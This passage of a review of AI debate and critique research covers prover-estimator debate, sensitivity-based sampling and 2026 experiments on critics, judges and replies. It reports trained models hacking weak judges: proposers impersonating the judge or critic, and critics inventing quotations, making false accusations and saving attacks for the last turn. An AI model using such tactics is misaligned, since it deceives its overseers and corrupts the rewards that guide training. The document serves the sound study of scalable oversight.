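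The researchers call an argument stable if small errors about its parts have only a limited effect on its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ times ε. Li and colleagues use the same ρ to measure an argument's sensitivity. It is about 4 for the majority of papers and 100 for the 100 steps. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that 90% confidence in each subclaim should justify something like 95% confidence in the main claim. With 100 independent steps that all have to be right, 90% confidence in each would justify less than 0.01% confidence in the conclusion.

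The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, so when Bob gives an honest estimate, or the human judge corrects him, Alice gains more than she lost in earlier rounds. With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. An Alice who answers only 80% of questions correctly earns at most 80% of that amount, plus a small margin that Bob can reduce by computing more.

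### The limits of prover-estimator debate

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice requires a good Bob. The proof that one exists works by repeatedly adjusting Bob's estimates until Alice can't distinguish them from the truth. Developers can't run that procedure because it requires the correct answers to questions that nobody can feasibly answer, so training would have to find a good Bob some other way.

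Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The researchers recommend training him for several steps for each of hers, so that he can adapt to her latest strategy before she learns from the result. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so a real debate couldn't split an argument into 100 parts at once. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, which gives models a reason to answer correctly in general, but the judge may still be misled about a particular bill.

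A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. The corrected definition limits the chance of error in each subclaim taken alone, whereas the old one used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims.

In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that the protocol solved the physics examples. A judge could already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting long, fragile arguments that are correct, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that. Unlike blanket rejection, though, it can accept stable arguments without the judge reading them in full, even though a dishonest proposer is free to use obfuscated ones.

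A critique chain would need substantial changes to work this way. Critics would have to give a probability for each step instead of choosing one to attack. The proposer would have to return, choose a step where it thinks the critic is wrong, and break that step down further. The designer would have to score each critic on whether its estimates agreed with those at the next level, and have a person check the last level. The no-flaw claim would become a probability, so a critic could say there is a 20% chance of an error in the bill without finding it.

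The paper also suggests a simpler experiment that would suit a critique chain. One model writes an argument, then that model and an opposing model read it step by step and estimate the probability that each claim is true. A large difference between their estimates would show where to look for a flaw. But if the argument is obfuscated, both models might give every claim a 99% chance of being true.

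### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

The sampling protocol of Li and colleagues asks even less of Bob, who only has to work out how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim. Its full rules are:

1. Alice gives an answer, splits it into subclaims, and says which are true. Everyone has agreed in advance on how the subclaims determine the answer, for example by majority. If her subclaims don't lead to her answer, she loses.
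2. Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those on which more depends, and Alice splits it in turn.
4. At the last level, the human judge checks the chosen subclaim. Alice wins if she was right about it.

To calculate ρ, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and that sum is ρ. He then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1-in-ρ chance of picking a subclaim that Alice got wrong.

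| What the conclusion requires | Weights | ρ | Chance of picking a false subclaim, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps are correct | 1 for each step | 100 | 1% |
| At least 50 of 99 papers support it, and Alice claims 66 | 1/17 for each of the 66 | 3.9 | 26% |
| The discount starts at 40 units, and at least two of three records show a single order | 1 for the threshold, ½ for each record | 2.5 | 40% |

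In the last row, Alice claims that the threshold is right and that all three records show a single order. A wrong threshold alone would make her conclusion false, but it would take two false records to do the same. Bob therefore checks the threshold 40% of the time and each record 20% of the time. In either case, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim.

In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, even against a dishonest Bob. If Alice's answer is wrong, an honest Bob will almost certainly catch her after enough repetitions, and he can follow the same procedure whatever she does. This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

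The drawback is the number of repetitions, which is proportional to ρᵈ for d levels. For the chance of missing a false answer to shrink as questions get longer, this number must also be multiplied by the logarithm of the question's size.

Li and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of judgments needed by any method that can only ask people for their judgments. A checker that is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments. With three levels and ρ at 4, it would need at least 52 to be right 90% of the time, even if it could see the entire argument and had help from an honest Bob.

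The protocol offers no shortcut for the argument with 100 necessary steps. If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice loses even when every step is correct. Raising the limit to 100 would allow her argument, but if one step were wrong, Bob would have only a 1% chance per run of finding it, and checking all 100 steps would be quicker. Splitting the argument into ten groups of ten doesn't help, because a ρ of 10 at each of two levels multiplies to 100.

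The repetitions also make the judge's mistakes more harmful. The theorem assumes that the final human judgment is always right. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of correct subclaims, and one failure in 300 runs were enough to reject an answer, about 95% of correct answers would be rejected. The designer would have to compare failure rates instead, and these could be close. In the three-level example, if the judge also wrongly accepted 1% of false subclaims, a correct answer would fail 1% of runs and a false one might fail as few as 2.5%.

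A critique chain that used the protocol would replace the critic's choice of target with a random draw based on calculated weights. The proposer would have to state how the conclusion depends on each part, and the judge would have to accept this account before anyone checked the parts. The proposer would then have to break down whichever part was drawn, and the whole process would have to run many times. Bob calculates weights and draws a random subclaim, so an ordinary program could do much of the critic's work. A critic that can find flaws would still save time, because it could go straight to the tax instead of waiting for a random draw to reach it.

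### Making an argument less fragile

Both protocols encourage proposers to support their answers with overlapping evidence. In the code review example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a proposer defends a large change to a program by supplying many tests. No single test proves that the code works, but together they can make this likely even if a few are unreliable. A proposer who puts all the code into one tangled function, where neither side can tell what might be wrong, would find it much harder to contest a reviewer's low estimates.

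Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks less sensitive to errors by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against one person's careless judgment but doesn't make the argument less fragile, since a bill's total still depends on every line even if three people check each one. Calculating the total in three separate ways and requiring two to agree would be better at the top level, but if each calculation had 100 necessary steps, each would have the same problem.

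The prover-estimator researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use debate for uncertain claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. In the invoice example, a program would confirm that 5% of $900 is $45, but the judge would still have to decide whether the supplier taxes the discounted price. The proposer could support its answer with the written terms, earlier invoices and the supplier's tax records.

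## Whether a reply to the critique helps

A proposer that answers an objection to its bill is writing a critique of a critique, as the second critic in a chain does, but the proposer has a stake in the answer. Experiments that add or remove the proposer's reply therefore come closest to comparing the two methods directly. Four teams ran such experiments in 2026. Two of them trained their models, and the other two only prompted them.

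In principle, a reply can help the judge or mislead them, because a proposer trying to win will defend a wrong bill as readily as a correct one. A reply should help most when many critiques are false and the judge can tell a sound defence from an unsound one.

### Removing the replies

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. In each of five pairings, a stronger model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged. The judge always received the problem and the proposed answer. In one version it received nothing else. In the others it also received the proposer's further arguments (open consultancy), a single critique, or the critique followed by two rounds of speeches from both sides (full debate).

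The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy gives a high score to a judge who approves everything when most answers are right. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the judge's approvals and one for its rejections, each combining precision and recall. Suppose 70 of 100 bills are correct. A judge who approves all 100 is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 82 for approvals and 0 for rejections, so its macro-F1 is 41 out of 100. A judge who approves 63 of the correct bills and rejects 21 of the wrong ones is 84% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 81.

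The table's first two columns of figures give differences in macro-F1, in points. The last two show the effect of adding the speeches to a transcript that already had a critique.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Full debate against consultancy | One critique against the answer alone | Verdicts the speeches left unchanged | Change in error rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 96.3% | +0.8 |
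| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 99.2% | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 94.1% | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 93.6% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 86.6% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The size of the advantage depends partly on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the judge in the first pairing gained 7.3 points from debate instead of 14.0. The researchers have since added three pairings on mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy in two of them.

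Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. The later speeches hardly changed the error rate. For the first pairing, they raised the cost of critiques and verdicts on all the code problems from about $21 to $58.

But these figures don't isolate the effect of the proposer's reply, because the researchers removed speeches by both the critic and the proposer, and both sides wrote each round at the same time. The critic could also agree with the proposer, and did so in 67% to 82% of cases, depending on the pairing. In those cases there was no objection to answer, so replies had little chance to change the verdict.

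In the weakest pairing, the speeches turned 104 of the judge's rejections into approvals and only 28 approvals into rejections. Mistaken rejections fell from 11.4% of all cases to 7.5%, while mistaken approvals rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. Total errors stayed almost the same, but a developer using these verdicts as rewards would have rewarded more wrong answers.

### When a judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic claims. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the other two.

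The first condition compares the critic with a judge who sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was slightly worse than that judge or less than one point better, so the judge had little to gain from listening to it. A more obvious measure, whether a debater is better at checking answers than at finding them, did not predict the results, because every debater was, including those in the unsuccessful pairings.

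A further test supports this explanation. The researchers kept the transcripts from the first pairing and replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written them. Macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while macro-F1 after debate rose only from 83.3 to 83.7. This shrank debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler prompt, the advantage shrank to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

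The second condition is that the judge keeps checking the answer itself when it has a critique. The researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer 67% to 82% of the time when there was no critic, but only 16% to 31% when there was one. It tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. In the three successful pairings, judges continued to check.

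In one of the successful cases, a program had to decide whether a tree with a given number of points could have a given total size. The critic objected that the program's lower limit was too low. The judge then tried an example neither side had mentioned, a tree with three points and a total size of three. The judge worked out that the real minimum was five and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge did much worse with an equally good critique. The critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. In a table, the judge credited the program with a special rule for zero that it did not have, then approved it with 99% confidence. A critique chain could fail in the same way, because a short final question does not help if the judge makes up the answer.

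The critics wrongly approved 7% to 20% of all answers, and invented objections to correct answers in about 1% to 2% of puzzle cases and 3% to 11% of code cases. In one code case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a step and said the program failed. The proposer pointed out the missing step in its reply, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge that could run the program would have found that it worked.

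The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The successful judges were also more capable overall, so the two conditions may partly reflect general ability. No person checked Claude's review of the transcripts. Before building either a chain or a debate, a designer could still measure both conditions on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

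### Choosing the answers that survive

These results concern a judge's verdicts on fixed answers, but in training the answers change to suit the judge. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated some of this pressure without training anything. For each question, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then gave a one-word verdict on each exchange, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to "yes".

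They could then simulate a proposer that tries harder to win by drawing n answers and keeping the one that the judge rates highest. If there are N answers in all and r is an answer's rank, counting up from the worst, the chance of selecting it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and n = 10, the top-rated answer has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a random draw. The researchers applied the same formula in reverse to critiques, so a critic with a higher n is more likely to use the critiques that lower the judge's rating most. They measured how often the selected answer was correct.

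On ten coding questions with no critic, selecting answers that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy, a form of judge hacking. Adding a critique reversed this effect on the coding questions and reduced it on formal proofs in Lean. On visual puzzles, the same selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points.

A reply to the critique raised accuracy further on the coding questions and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it made the judge more favourable to the selected proofs, but fewer of them were correct. To see whether extra text explained the gains, the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest critique and reply combined. The critique and reply still did better on code and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean.

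Selecting the strongest of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy as using an ordinary one, and the same was true of replies. This doesn't show that a stronger critic is useless, because the researchers' method becomes noisier as selection gets stricter and could have missed a small benefit.

The effect also varied between coding questions. On five of the ten, selecting harder helped, because the stronger critiques more often gave a specific input on which the program seemed to fail. On another question, none of the critic's attempts found a working counterexample, and selecting the most persuasive attempt made things worse.

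A persuasive counterexample can contain a mistake. One coding question includes a simple case in which someone starts in the middle of a row of three squares and steps at random to a neighbouring square until they have visited all three. The proposer's formula gives an average of 6 steps. One critique also calculated 6 and left the judge 59% in favour of the formula. Another gave the average as 4, and the judge's support fell to zero. The true average is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the formula, but did so for a wrong reason. In its reply, the proposer could have truthfully corrected the 4 while still defending a false formula.

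According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, averaging the judge's ratings over many ordinary critiques of an answer improved accuracy a great deal. Using the same number of samples to find the single most damaging critique added little, except on code when the proposer could reply. A designer who can sample ten critiques may therefore do better to have the judge rate the answer separately with each one and average the ratings than to show the judge only the most damaging critique.

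The researchers gave the models unusually adversarial instructions, forbidding the critic to concede that an answer was right and the proposer to concede that it was wrong. To save money, they also turned off the models' hidden reasoning, so critics often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust them. The main results rest on only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 solved each of them in at least one of its eight attempts but in no more than 60%. The general pattern was similar, though, on 30 questions chosen more randomly.

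### Training against a critic

In an earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained a model to debate a copy of itself. Each copy defended an assigned answer to a question about a story that the judge could not see. Because the researchers chose the answers, the experiment could show whether training helped the judge, but not whether it taught the model to give better answers.

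Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the second possibility in their 2026 experiments on mathematics problems. They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both proposer and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. It gave eight separate verdicts on each answer. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the model for being right.

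| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the answer | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the correct answers. The gain of two points is modest, and the researchers somewhat overstate its certainty because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs with different settings and compared them with three ordinary runs.

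The critic made a bigger difference later in training. Without one, the judge's approval kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. The proposer learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the proposer did not learn to impersonate the judge or critic, although it still took shortcuts. On work with no known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the two-point difference alone would indicate.

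In preliminary experiments, adding a reply to the critique made no difference with the ordinary judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge became unreliable fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly with a critique and a reply. With the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the ordinary judge with only a critique.

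Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. One divided the answer into short numbered steps, and the other showed the judge two answers and asked which was better. Both did worse than the ordinary method, and the proposer learned to exploit the comparisons faster. Wen and colleagues had suggested that comparing two pieces of work is easier than assessing one. That may be true of honest work, but comparing answers did not protect this judge from a model learning to win its approval.

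### What critics learn to say

The critic in these experiments learned one useful habit, pointing out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to quibble over the wording of a problem, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. By quibbling, it sometimes won one or two of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority.

Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the proposer's answer, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capitals. In their account of the project, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques demanding that the judge reject an answer because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When the proposer could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations against the critic. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when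 it saw both sides than when it saw the critique alone.

Training worked only because the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won almost every time. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The limits did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. A critic can easily point out that 5% of $900 is $45 in 150 words, but that may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long proof. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

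They also asked whether a critic could do better with a more honest reward. They trained one critic to say whether an answer was right, and it learned this fairly well. They rewarded another for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking the answer or supporting it. This critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or reluctant to change its mind. So a critic may know that the tax is wrong and still not get the judge to see it. Getting the judge to see the error is the second of the two conditions Elasky and colleagues identified.

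Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment in which critics learned similar tricks and made the judge less reliable as training went on. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B and worked on easier mathematics problems, and the judge was usually the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to attack every answer in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the answer was correct, let the proposer respond, and then attacked the answer in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The results come from a single training run of each kind.

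The proposer's answers still became more accurate, and with the weak judge they improved more than without a critic. This is possible because training compares a model's attempts with one another. Suppose, for illustration, that relentless criticism leads the judge to reject 80% of correct bills and 95% of wrong ones. A correct bill still earns a reward four times as often as a wrong one, so the proposer still learns to get bills right. But the same verdicts would be almost useless as advice to a customer.

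That difference explains why Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer when people use the model, and they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In one test, they instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The judge became less accurate, but the proposer improved about as much as before. However, the same model plays both roles, so training also rewards it for bluffing. The researchers leave open how debate training affects deception in other settings.

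### Why the results differ

The table shows what happened when researchers added replies to an exchange that already had a critique. It leaves out the experiment with the Llama judge, where the longer version also gave the critic an extra turn.

| Experiment | Task | How the judge decided | Effect of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Code and visual puzzles | After reasoning | No measurable change in the judge's performance |
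| Arcadia Alignment | Code and visual puzzles | One word | Selected answers more accurate |
| Arcadia Alignment | Formal proofs | One word | Selected answers less accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues, ordinary judge | Mathematics | After reasoning | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Mathematics | Without reasoning, in under 50 words | Trained model more accurate |

Judge strength explains part of the pattern. A judge that can work through an answer and a critique on its own has little need for a reply, while one that can't must rely on what the debaters tell it. But replies don't help every weak judge. The smallest judge in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues became more agreeable after hearing them, but no more accurate. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about the coding questions, the results with critiques and replies hardly changed.

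The studies also measured different things. Elasky and colleagues counted yes-or-no verdicts, while Arcadia Alignment used the judge's exact probabilities to rank 50 answers to one question. Suppose the judge gives a correct bill and a wrong one each a 60% chance of being right, and replies change these to 70% and 55%. The judge still approves both, so the count of verdicts doesn't change, but anyone choosing between the two bills now picks the correct one. Replies could therefore be of little help to a judge who has to accept or reject one answer but a lot of help to a developer comparing many.

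The kind of task matters because it determines whether the judge can check a reply. In a dispute about code, the proposer can work through the critic's example line by line, and the judge can follow. Whether a Lean proof is valid may depend on the exact name of a theorem in a large library. A judge who doesn't know the library has to trust the proposer, which may be why replies did harm on Lean proofs. No experiment tested this explanation, and for Lean a developer would just run the proof checker.

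The proposer's training probably explains the disagreement over whether the critic needs to improve. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic was enough. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. A proposer limited to 50 ready-made answers has few ways to exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses, but one trained for a long time can discover a trick that the critic always misses and use it on every question.

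A reply also changes who speaks last, so the final, untested statement is a defence of the answer instead of an attack on it. With only a critique, the critic has the last word and also has the advantage of reading the answer before writing. Some of the benefit that the weakened judge got from replies may have come from this change in order, and the critic's late attacks in the four-turn experiment show what can happen when the critic speaks last again. None of the four teams separated the effect of the order from the effect of the reply's content.

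### The comparison nobody has run

No known study replaces the proposer's reply with a critique from an independent second critic. Such an experiment would directly test the difference between a debate and a critique chain. The judge would see the same answers and first critiques in three versions: alone, with the proposer's reply, and with a second critic's assessment of the critique. The same model would write the reply and the assessment, at the same length and in the same position.

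The results would be most informative if the researchers separated true critiques from false ones. When the first critic falsely claims that the discount starts at 50 units, the proposer and the second critic should both say that it starts at 40, and the two replies should help the judge equally. When the first critic correctly says that the tax should be $45, the proposer has a reason to defend $50, while the second critic is free to agree. If the second critic helped the judge more on true critiques and just as much on false ones, the proposer's stake in the answer would be harmful. If the proposer helped more on false critiques, its stake would be useful because it motivates the proposer to search for the best defence. If the two helped equally on both, designers could treat the reply as an ordinary second level of critique.

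Both writers would need the same freedom to concede. If the researchers forbade only the proposer to concede, as Arcadia Alignment's instructions did, an advantage for the second critic might come from that rule rather than its independence. They should also give both writers the same access to the proposer's private working, since a proposer with access to its reasons for choosing $50 would have information that the second critic lacked.

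The comparison would be harder to make in training. If the second critic were rewarded for defeating the first, it would have the same incentive as the proposer to get the judge to approve the answer. Researchers would instead need to reward it for assessing the critique correctly, which requires either known answers or another critic to check its work.

A version with prompted models would be much simpler. Elasky and colleagues published the outputs of their experiments, including the answers and first critiques, so other researchers would only have to add the second critics' assessments and collect new verdicts.
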